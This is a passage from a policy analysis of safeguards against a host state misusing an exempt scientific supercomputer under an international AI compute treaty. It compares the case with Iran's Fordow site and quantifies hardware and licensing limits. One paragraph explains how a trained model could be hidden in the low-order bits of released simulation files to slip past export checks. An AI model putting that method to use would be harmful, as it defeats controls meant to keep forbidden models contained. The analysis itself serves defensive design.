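| Two | 348 | They stand idle, with nearly all their equipment in place | Idle |

Iran agreed to much stronger measures elsewhere. It agreed to disable one cascade at Natanz, its larger enrichment site, by removing the rotors and injecting epoxy resin into the pipes, and to fill the openings of a reactor vessel at Arak with concrete. At Fordow it removed about two-thirds of the centrifuges but left four of the remaining cascades with all their equipment except the pipes that could connect one cascade to another.

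In 2018 the United States left the agreement and reimposed sanctions. On 5 November 2019 Iran wrote to the IAEA asking for inspectors to be at Fordow the next day. The inspectors saw the cylinder connected to the two cascades that had been spinning since January 2016, according to the IAEA's *November 2019 Board Report* (2019). Al-Monitor (2019), citing a later IAEA document, reported that enrichment began on 9 November. Iran had taken three days to turn the site back into an enrichment plant after using it as a research centre for almost four years.

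### What Fordow implies for the three premises

The other parties learned of the change immediately, but only because Iran invited the inspectors to watch. Iran wanted the change to be seen because it was trying to make the remaining parties compensate it for the sanctions. Inspectors would probably have caught a secret attempt too. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019) judged that the IAEA would almost certainly detect an effort to make bomb material at Iran's known plants, and that Iran would more likely use hidden ones.

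Fordow was a weak test of the second premise, because Iran owned the plant and its Russian partners had only a project inside it. Iran did risk losing that project and went ahead anyway. A host state would have more to lose at a centre with a dozen foreign owners and several hundred foreign users, but a government that had decided to train a forbidden model would already have accepted a much larger dispute.

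The third premise held up poorly. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, first insisted that the isotope project would continue, according to KSL's *Russia suspends project with Iran due to uranium enrichment*. TVEL, the Russian state company doing the work, suspended it on 5 December, four weeks after Iran had connected the cylinder. TVEL said that traces of uranium in the shared room would make the isotopes unsuitable for medical use. World Nuclear News' *Russia suspends Fordow project in Iran* reports that an American waiver allowing foreign companies to work at Fordow was also due to end on 15 December. A second Al-Monitor article (2019) denies that the suspension meant Russia was reducing its support for Iran.

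Britain, France and Germany began the agreement's dispute procedure in January 2020, about ten weeks after the breach, but this did not stop the centrifuges. Iran began enriching to 20 per cent at Fordow in January 2021 and to 60 per cent in November 2022. American aircraft bombed the site in June 2025, more than five and a half years after enrichment resumed.

The response was slow partly because the parties disagreed about who was to blame. Russian officials called the enrichment a consequence of the American withdrawal. Even the Arms Control Association's *New IAEA Report Details Iran’s Retaliatory Moves*, which considers the breach a very serious escalation, finds Iran's frustration understandable. A state that seizes an exempt computing centre will probably also claim that someone else broke the agreement first, and some of the owners may agree.

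The parties also had time to wait. The Arms Control Association thought that the enrichment posed no near-term threat by itself, and a rough calculation agrees. Enriching natural uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort, and an Iranian centrifuge of this type provides about 0.9 a year. All 1,044 would provide 940. By the IAEA report's fractions, uranium already at 3.5 per cent has had six-tenths of the necessary work, and uranium at 20 per cent has had nine-tenths:

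From natural uranium: 5,000 ÷ 940 ≈ 5.3 years

From 3.5 per cent: 2,000 ÷ 940 ≈ 2.1 years

From 20 per cent: 500 ÷ 940 ≈ 6 months

The calculation leaves out the time needed to rearrange the cascades. Owners who took ten weeks to begin a dispute would still have had years to finish it, at least while Iran had little enriched uranium. By contrast, a run of 10^26 FLOP at an exempt centre the size of JUPITER would take seven weeks.

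The remaining centrifuges gave Iran a quick way to respond if the United States broke the agreement, which it did. Iran said it could reverse its own breaches just as quickly if the sanctions ended, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran's enriched uranium stock grows at Fordo, IAEA confirms* (2019). Iran might have refused to sign if the negotiators had insisted on an empty site. Governments that distrust a compute agreement may want an exempt centre on their own territory for the same reason, so an eager offer to host one is reason for some suspicion.

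### The consortium proposals of 2025

In spring 2025, negotiators from the United States and Iran discussed a regional consortium that would enrich uranium for Iran and its neighbours. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were possible members. The negotiators disagreed less about joint ownership than about location. The United States wanted the enrichment to take place outside Iran, and Iran insisted on keeping it at home. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June, before the two governments had settled the question, and no such consortium appears to have begun work since.

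Each side's position made sense given the history. Iran had already owned part of a plant abroad and received no uranium from it, while the United States had seen Iran restart a plant at home in three days. Iran would still have controlled a site on its own territory, even with foreign owners on the board.

The same dispute could arise over an exempt computing centre, but it would be easier to settle because states have less need to host the machine themselves. A country that depends on foreign enrichment fears losing the fuel for its power stations. Researchers can use a distant supercomputer over a network and keep copies of their results. If the host cut off a climate group, the group's project would be delayed, but no country's electricity supply would be at risk.

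### Limits of the nuclear comparison

An enrichment plant builds up a stock of enriched uranium that other states can remove. Under the 2015 agreement Iran could keep only 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, and it shipped about 11 tonnes to Russia that December. By the calculation above, a state that starts from natural uranium needs more than twice as long to break out as one that starts from uranium enriched to 3.5 per cent. Removing the stock therefore lengthens breakout time even if the plant keeps running.

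A supercomputer has no comparable output. Five years of simulating clouds leave its capacity unchanged, and shipping the results abroad doesn't slow a later training run. The members could deny the host a head start by keeping trained models away from the site, but only if the host couldn't get a similar model elsewhere. They could reliably lengthen breakout time only by removing chips, which would take the same capacity away from researchers.

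The forbidden product is also much harder to contain. Highly enriched uranium is a physical substance that its owner must guard and turn into a weapon, and inspectors can sometimes detect traces of it. A trained model can be copied over a network in minutes or hours, and either the host state or foreign staff could steal it. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company yet met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, so none was likely to stop an insider or a criminal syndicate.

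In some ways, multinational ownership should restrain the host of a supercomputer more than the host of an enrichment plant. Belfield points out that each kind of equipment on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. A host that seized a supercomputer would therefore struggle to get spare parts. Chips also age faster than centrifuges, which can run for decades. Operators usually replace a large supercomputer after five to seven years, when the members could reconsider its size or move it to another country.

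Neither advantage helps much during the breakout. If five per cent of the chips failed each year and the host could not replace them, about 97 per cent would still work after 244 days. Ageing also matters less under an agreement that restricts new chips, because a six-year-old machine might remain one of the fastest in the world.

### Shared centres and national licences

Foreign owners might fail to stop a seizure, so the case for a shared centre depends on whether it is safer than a national centre under licence. In a national centre, the state already controls the building and employs the operators, so it has nothing to seize. It needs only to order its staff to run a different program and keep the inspectors out.

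The three premises leave out a practical obstacle to a host taking over a shared centre. If foreigners hold the passwords and run the network, a host that expels them loses the people who know the machine. Without an experienced team, the host might take months to get large jobs running steadily, as the Apertus engineers did even on their own computer. This obstacle disappears if enough of the staff are the host's own citizens, or if the host can hire or coerce the others.

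However, larger shared centres would give each host more chips to seize. If the agreement exempted 48,000 chips in total, twelve national centres would have 4,000 each, while three shared centres would have 16,000 each. On the MIRI draft's assumptions, a state that took over a national centre would need four years for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, while the host of a shared centre would need one. Sharing would leave inspectors with three sites instead of twelve. Members could avoid the added seizure risk by keeping shared centres as small as national ones, but the largest simulations would then benefit less.

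A shared centre spreads skill more widely than a national one, which trains mostly its own country's engineers. It might send experienced people home to thirty countries, and Khan's career shows how widely even one person can spread such knowledge. The danger is smaller in computing than in uranium enrichment because developers publish much of what they know about running large clusters, and because a returning engineer would have no large cluster to use under a low cap. Restricting the centre to simulation would reduce the danger further.

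National licences would be hard to distribute fairly. The NPT promises its members the right to peaceful nuclear technology, but the IAEA report records complaints from states without nuclear weapons that the weapon states and other advanced suppliers had backed away from sharing it. A compute agreement that licensed existing machines would favour the United States, China, Japan and a few European countries. Licensing one machine for every state that asked would multiply the number of sites. Shared centres avoid both problems while giving the other states access, provided that those states receive useful amounts of computing time.

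The experts also considered a rule that only multinational plants could enrich uranium. They thought states without nuclear weapons would probably accept it only if it applied to everyone and the nuclear powers took further steps towards disarmament. In computing, it would be difficult to make Brazil or Indonesia use a shared centre while the American and Chinese governments kept their own exempt supercomputers.

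A shared centre seems safer than a nationally licensed one of the same size, but mainly because of who operates the machine, as formal shared ownership adds little.

### Lawful withdrawal

A host state might also leave the agreement openly under its terms, as treaties usually allow. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that letting governments leave makes them more likely to join and less likely to cheat. He recommends letting a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice. That is fairly short, since about 72 per cent of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had longer notice periods.

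Finke chose a four-month notice period partly because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long. He was considering a country outside the agreement that has acquired enough chips to catch up with the members and is starting to build. Four months' notice would let a member leave in time to stay ahead. The host of an exempt centre, however, would already have a finished machine. On the day its notice expired, it could start a run that the agreement forbids, with no legal duty to stop.

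The operators should therefore shut the machine down and ship out the chips while the agreement still binds the host. To allow this, the centre's convention could end the exemption on the day the host gives notice. Removing 100 of JUPITER's roughly 6,000 nodes a day would take 60 days, half the notice period. That rate is a guess, but it would be easy to test before the centre opened. If the host blocked the first lorry, it would reveal its intentions almost four months before the agreement stopped binding it.

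The IAEA's experts suggested that the host of a nuclear plant could give up its right to leave the NPT, accept inspections that continue after it leaves, or promise to return equipment it had obtained through the partnership. Returning the equipment is the best of these options for a computing centre, because few governments would agree never to leave, and inspectors who remained after a withdrawal could only report what the machine was doing.

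North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT exposed a gap in the notice rules. The treaty requires three months' notice, which North Korea gave in 1993 and suspended one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it ended the suspension and claimed that only one day of notice remained. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, and he leaves such contested cases outside his proposal. Negotiators could close this gap by making notice lapse when it is suspended, so that a state would have to begin the full notice period again.

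A host might also leave the centre's convention but stay in the compute agreement, which the experts call "going national" in the nuclear case. It could then say it had broken no promise about AI and only wanted to run its own science machine. But the exemption would belong to the shared centre, so the cap would apply to the machine as soon as the host left. Letting the host apply for a national licence while the chips were still in the building would reward it for leaving.

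The departing host would have a fair claim to its share of the machine's remaining value. Suppose it had paid 15 per cent of the cost of a €388 million machine like LUMI-AI and left after three years. If the machine lost its value evenly over five years, it would then be worth about €155 million, and the other members would owe the host about €23 million. They could pay that as soon as the last chip had left the host's territory. Researchers could move their saved files to another centre and continue there after some delay.

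If the whole agreement ended because a major power had left, the host should not keep the machine just because it is on the host's territory. The owners could divide the chips in proportion to what each had paid, so a host with a 15 per cent share would keep 3,600 of 24,000. Alternatively, the members might agree that advanced AI had become safe enough to raise the cap, and the centre could then continue without an exemption.

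## Making an exempt centre harder to misuse

Owners who doubt that they could stop a seizure in time can still choose a machine that trains AI badly. There are several ways to do this, most of which have drawbacks for researchers. Some are built into the hardware and would still work after the host's police took over the building, while others would last only until the host changed the settings.

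### Arithmetic precision

Article VII(4) of the MIRI draft would let the treaty's technical agency restrict how precisely chips calculate. Simulations often need 64-bit numbers because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps, but AI chips have special circuits for the less precise 8-bit and 16-bit numbers used in training. A machine without those circuits could still train a model, but much more slowly, because it would have to use 32-bit or 64-bit numbers.

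NVIDIA's B200 shows how large the difference is. Uchino, Ozaki and Imamura (2026), in *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization*, list its top speed as 4,500 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers, 75 trillion with 32-bit numbers and 37 trillion with 64-bit numbers. Suppose an exempt centre had 24,000 of these chips, with all the circuits for lower precision permanently disabled. At half the theoretical 32-bit speed, the machine would perform:

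24,000 × (7.5 × 10^13) × 0.5 = 9 × 10^17 operations a second

On a machine with the restricted chips, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take 13 days and one of 5 × 10^26 FLOP about 18 years. JUPITER, using 8-bit numbers, would need 12 hours for the first and 244 days for the second. If the danger line were 10^26 FLOP and the members wanted a run of that size to take at least three years, the centre could hold about 28,000 of the restricted chips, but only 1,100 H100s. Researchers could still train modest scientific models. Using the whole restricted machine, GraphCast would take less than four hours to train and ESM3 about two weeks.

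The restriction would survive a seizure only if the manufacturer made it permanent. This seems feasible, because chip makers already permanently disable parts of some finished chips and sell those chips as cheaper models. But nobody appears to offer such a chip for this purpose. A limit in firmware, the software built into a chip, would be easier to introduce but also easier for a host to remove.

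### Rebuilding 64-bit results from 8-bit ones

NVIDIA's recent designs make a precision limit more harmful to science. The table uses Uchino and colleagues' figures for three of its chips.

| Chip | 64-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | 8-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 37 | 4,500 | 120 |
| B300 | 1.2 | 4,500 | 3,750 |
| Rubin | 33 | 17,500 | 530 |

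If inspectors disabled the low-precision circuits on a centre's B300s, researchers would be left with about a thirtieth of the 64-bit speed of the same number of B200s. NVIDIA expects scientists to make up the difference with software that rebuilds 64-bit results from low-precision ones. In October 2025 it added a version of the usual method, the Ozaki scheme, to its standard matrix arithmetic library.

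The newer form of the scheme replaces each large number with its remainders after division by several small ones. To multiply 17 by 23 using only single-digit multiplication, for example, a computer could divide both by 7, 8 and 9. The remainders are 3, 1 and 8 for 17, and 2, 7 and 5 for 23. Multiplying them in pairs gives 6, 7 and 40, and dividing again by 7, 8 and 9 leaves 6, 7 and 4. The only number below 504 (7 × 8 × 9) with those three remainders is 391, the right answer.

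Real programs do this with whole matrices. Uchino and colleagues use 12 divisors, each of which needs three 8-bit matrix multiplications, so one 64-bit matrix multiplication becomes 36 8-bit ones. An older form of the scheme needs 121 for comparable accuracy. The new method also uses a lot of memory, about 55 GB of working space for two matrices with 16,384 rows and columns. On the B200, which has fast 64-bit circuits, it ran at 0.7 to 1.9 times the speed of the ordinary method for large matrices and was slower for small ones.

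The gain should be larger on chips with weak 64-bit circuits. NVIDIA gives a rebuilt 64-bit speed of about 200 trillion operations a second for Rubin, six times its native speed. In *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)*, Matsuoka (2026) calculates upper limits of 135 trillion for the B300 and 473 trillion for Rubin, using a model that he has only partly tested. Matsuoka, who directs the RIKEN centre that runs Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, argues that 8-bit circuits can do most of the matrix work in science. His exceptions include a large three-dimensional Fourier transform, which converts values on a grid into waves. It would take 63 to 87 milliseconds on a B300, compared with 13 if memory speed were the only limit.

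Researchers are still extending the method to lower-precision arithmetic. *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (2025) showed that it works with 8-bit circuits on a consumer graphics chip, and *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) extends it to 4-bit circuits. According to Matsuoka, the Genesis Mission has named this kind of software its fallback for 64-bit work, although AMD, NVIDIA's main rival, seems less convinced that software is enough.

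A precision limit would therefore work for a centre that bought chips with strong 64-bit circuits, but would severely limit one that bought B300s. The software also makes low-precision operations a less reliable sign of AI training, because a climate program using the Ozaki scheme would perform many of them.

Limiting the rate of operations, which Article VII(4) also allows, might work better. Matsuoka gives the example of a simple grid simulation that performs half an operation for each byte it reads from memory. A B300 reads about 8 trillion bytes a second, enough for 4 trillion operations. In his model, reproducing each 64-bit operation takes 37 low-precision ones, so the simulation would need about 150 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 3 per cent of the chip's top speed. MIRI assumes that training uses 50 per cent. A limit of 150 trillion operations a second would therefore slow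 training about seventeenfold without slowing this simulation, if the software performed as well as the model predicts. Chemistry programs that multiply large matrices would slow down much more, and the limit would be no harder to remove than other firmware.

### Fugaku's language model

Fugaku, a large supercomputer without AI accelerators, has 158,976 general-purpose processors. Each performs about 3 trillion 64-bit operations a second and 12 trillion 16-bit ones, according to *Digital transformation of droplet/aerosol infection risk assessment realized on "Fugaku"* (2021). The whole machine has about the same 16-bit performance as 2,000 H100s.

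A Japanese team trained a language model on it anyway. Tokyo Tech's *Release of "Fugaku-LLM"* (2024) describes a model with 13 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 380 billion tokens of mostly Japanese text. The usual rule of thumb gives:

6 × (1.3 × 10^10) × (3.8 × 10^11) ≈ 3 × 10^22 FLOP

That is three times the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold and 3 per cent of its limit. The team used 13,824 processors, less than a tenth of the machine. The team first had to adapt American training software, and it made matrix multiplication six times faster and communication three times faster. It published its code, so a government that seized Fugaku would not have to repeat this work.

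If all of Fugaku ran at half its theoretical 16-bit speed, it would take 12 days to reach 10^24 FLOP and 16 years to reach 5 × 10^26. Its lack of accelerators makes a very large run impractical, but a smaller forbidden run is still possible. A host could remove this limit only by replacing the processors, which would amount to building a new computer.

Such a machine can still be excellent for science. *Large-scale Neural Network Quantum States for ab initio Quantum Chemistry Simulations* (2025) lists Fugaku as first in the world on HPCG, a benchmark that depends heavily on memory speed, as many simulations do. The main drawback is higher electricity use. A coarser version of ICON needed 4.4 times as much power on general-purpose processors. The chemistry project described in the 2025 paper trains small transformers on Fugaku to describe the electrons in molecules, so a ban on all neural-network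 training would stop some of the machine's scientific work.

### Limits on the links between chips

A fixed set, in which chips have fast links only within their own group, would hinder training. It would still allow inference, the use of finished models, because each copy of a model runs independently of the others. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips.

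In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), supervised by MIRI, measured the traffic between two small machines with four graphics chips in all. Training sent gigabytes a second between the machines, while inference stayed below a megabyte a second once the model had loaded. A training method that synchronised the machines only once every 500 steps cut total traffic about a hundredfold but still produced obvious bursts. They propose a limit of about one megabyte a second. They did not test weather simulation or other scientific work, and they measured traffic with software whose readings the machines' owner could easily have falsified.

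For a tightly coupled simulation, the limit would be ruinous. Take the weather model whose chips each handle a cube with 100 boxes along each side, and put 125 chips in a group, five along each side. At every step the group sends the values on its outer faces:

6 × 500² × 10 × 8 bytes = 120 megabytes

At 20 steps a second, that comes to 2.4 gigabytes a second. The table compares the effect on this simulation with the effect on training a 70-billion-parameter model. In that training, each group sends about 280 gigabytes every time it averages. The table assumes that an ordinary training step takes ten seconds, that chips wait while data moves, and that averaging less often does not harm the model.

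| Link out of each group | Weather simulation | Training that averages at every step | Training that averages every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte a second | 2,400 times slower | 28,000 times slower | 57 times slower |
| 2.4 gigabytes a second | 2 times slower | 13 times slower | 2 per cent slower |

If the links between groups of chips were fast enough for a large simulation, they would hardly hinder someone who trained a copy of an AI model on each group and averaged the copies infrequently. Dividing the chips into small groups therefore suits a centre that runs many independent jobs, but would defeat the purpose of one built for large simulations.

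Larger groups might be a reasonable compromise. The 1.25 km version of ICON fits on 4,096 chips and can simulate 30 years in about six months. A centre could have six groups of that size, with data transfer between them limited to one megabyte a second. A host confined to one group of H100-equivalents would take 3.9 years to complete a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, instead of about eight months on all six. Researchers would lose only the simulations that need more than 4,096 chips at once.

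Each group would need its own storage, because programs in different groups could otherwise exchange corrections through shared disks. Each group would also need a separate one-way line for its results. At one megabyte a second, sending out one saved state of the climate model would take 203 days.

If the slow links were ordinary cables, a host could buy fast cables and switches in advance and install them after the seizure. Nobody seems to have measured how long this would take, but it would probably be faster than building a data centre. Placing the six groups in six countries would avoid this problem.

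### Networks for neighbours

Grid simulations mostly exchange data between neighbouring blocks, so a centre could connect each chip only to its neighbours. Fugaku's network works roughly like this. *Scaling Neural-Network-Based Molecular Dynamics with Long-Range Electrostatic Interactions* (2025) describes it as a six-dimensional torus or mesh, a grid in which the ends of some rows of processors are joined to form rings.

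The evidence does not suggest that this would do much to prevent training. A team trained Fugaku's language model on that network, although it had to improve the communication software. Google connects its TPU v5e chips to their neighbours within groups of 256. *Democratizing AI* (2025) reports that Google reached 45 per cent of peak speed in a test of language-model training on 50,944 of these chips, compared with 32 per cent for another team's test on Frontier, which has a more general network. The models and chips differed, so the comparison is weak evidence of which network is better, but the neighbour links clearly did not prevent training.

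Averaging works well on such a network because the chips need only be connected in a ring. Each chip adds its own corrections to a running total and passes the total to the next chip. Once the total has gone round the ring, the chips pass the finished sum round again. In practice, they split the corrections into pieces so that every link stays busy.

A network that connects each chip only to its neighbours would slow some training methods, which send data between many distant chips, but it would also slow ECMWF's main forecasting model. Negotiators should therefore judge such a network by its effect on scientific performance and not count it as a safeguard.

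### Files going in and out

A centre could also control which files enter and leave. To train a language model, a host needs text or an existing model, and must then get the new model out. Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention limits on outgoing data as a way to stop thieves from stealing models, which can be hundreds of gigabytes in size.

Size limits work badly at a climate centre because its results are so large. A saved state of the 1.25 km ICON model is 125 times the size of a model with 70 billion parameters. If the state consists of 64-bit numbers, someone could hide the entire language model by changing the last binary digit of each number:

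17.5 × 10^12 bytes ÷ 8 = 2.2 × 10^12 numbers

2.2 × 10^12 bits ÷ 8 ≈ 270 gigabytes of hidden space

The change would be too small for most researchers to notice. The centre could prevent this particular method by rounding results before release, which would also make the files smaller. Inspectors would have to make exceptions for projects that need every digit, for example to restart a simulation elsewhere.

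Incoming files are easier to check, since a weather project doesn't need trillions of words of text. But the 15 trillion tokens used to train Apertus would take up about 60 terabytes at four bytes each, which fits on two or three of the largest hard disks. File controls could make covert diversion harder, though they would cause some delay. If the host seized the centre, it could openly carry the training data in and the finished model out on disks.

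### Licences that several states renew

The MIRI draft provides for chips that its Executive Council could disable remotely if it cannot verify how they are being used. A host could block the shutdown signal by disconnecting the chips from outside networks. Offline licences are safer because the chips would stop running unless the host obtained a renewal. O'Gara and colleagues suggest research into licences that several parties issue jointly, so that no single government could control the machine.

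Suppose five states other than the host hold keys, and each renewal needs signatures from three of them. The host would need the help of three foreign governments to keep training, but two governments could not stop the centre's research by refusing to sign. If the United States and China each insisted on a veto, however, a dispute between them could halt every simulation at the centre.

The length of the licence matters because the host could misuse the machine until the licence expired. On MIRI's assumptions about speed, a machine the size of JUPITER could perform 1.4 × 10^25 operations in a week, which is 14 times the draft's legal limit but 3 per cent of a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A weekly licence would be short enough if the danger threshold were that high, but if it were 10^24, the members would need to renew the licence every few hours. Researchers would lose little as long as renewals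 arrived on time, since a simulation can restart from its last saved state.

Each licence would carry the identity number of one chip and a serial number that rises with each new licence, so a host could not copy it to other chips or use it twice. The host would instead have to attack the chips, for example by tampering with the meter that counts their work. If each chip had its own key and a laboratory could break into ten chips a day, breaking into 24,000 would take more than six years. But a flaw common to all the chips might let the host unlock the whole machine at once.

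No existing chip appears secure enough to rely on after a seizure. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure devices would take two to five years to develop, but it assumes a state that still wants to avoid being caught. A host that had seized the centre would no longer care about being caught, and would have the chips in its own laboratories. Scher and Thiergart describe a stronger design, in which an enclosure destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. False alarms would destroy working chips, and enclosures could make repairs and cooling harder.

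### A site with little AI capacity

Members could place the centre in a country with few AI engineers, no leading AI company and no other large clusters. The host would then need longer to prepare to misuse the centre and could not start from an unpublished frontier model of its own, although the chips would run just as fast. Researchers elsewhere would notice little difference if the site had good network connections and reliable electricity, but the centre might have to pay more to attract staff.

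Seizing the centre would not give the host AI expertise, so the safeguard would still partly work. But the host could secretly recruit engineers beforehand, download a published model or get help from a more advanced ally. The members would therefore need to consider the host's allies as carefully as the host itself.

The host's military strength may matter more than its engineers. Scher and colleagues argue that gathering chips in known places makes them easier to disable, and that a credible threat to do so helps deter a breakout. They also expect that states could shut down a data centre with little harm to people nearby. Other members could credibly threaten a small country that has no nuclear weapons or powerful protector, but hardly the United States or China.

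### A ceiling on exempt capacity

A limit on the total number of exempt chips within one state's reach restricts how many the host could seize, so it works without locks or co-operation after a seizure. Researchers would have to either give up the largest simulations or wait in a queue. The limit would have to include spares and broken chips, which the MIRI draft counts as working until inspectors certify their destruction. The draft would also let the Executive Council limit the yearly production of AI chips, so that a state could not quickly add to what it had seized.

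Negotiators would have to choose the ceiling's unit of measurement carefully. A Rubin chip is about four times as fast as an H100 at half precision, so a ceiling of 16,000 H100-equivalents measured that way would allow about 3,950 Rubin chips. But at 8-bit precision a Rubin chip is nearly nine times as fast as an H100, so those 3,950 chips could take five and a half months to finish a training run that the ceiling was meant to stretch to a year. Measuring speed with the fastest arithmetic that developers can use for training would lower the limit to about 1,800 Rubin chips, and the limit would have to fall again if developers learned to train well with 4-bit numbers.

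The table orders the measures from those that would best survive a seizure to those that depend on the host's co-operation. Its times are for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Measure | Effect on forbidden training | Cost to science | After a seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on exempt chips | Half the chips, twice the running time | Smaller simulations or longer queues | Survives |
| 24,000 chips with low-precision circuits permanently disabled | 18 years instead of 244 days | Slower scientific AI, and a poor fit with some new chips | Survives |
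| Processors without AI accelerators, as in Fugaku | 16 years on the whole machine | More electricity for many programs | Survives |
| Groups of 4,096 chips in different countries | 3.9 years on one group | No simulation larger than one group | Survives |
| Site with little AI capacity | Longer preparation, same running time | Possibly higher staff costs | Partly survives, unless the host gets outside help |
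| Network for neighbours only | No useful delay shown | Slows programs that exchange data widely | Survives, with little benefit |
| Weekly licences from several states | Stops after at most a week's computing | Interruptions if states refuse to sign | Depends on chips that resist open attack, which are unproven |
| Precision or rate limits in firmware | Up to tens of times slower | Small for some simulations, severe for others | Lost if the host can replace the firmware |
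| Slow cables between groups in one building | 3.9 years until the host rewires them | No simulation larger than one group | Lost after rewiring |
| Checks on files | Makes it harder to bring in text or take out models | Delays and some loss of detail | Lost immediately |
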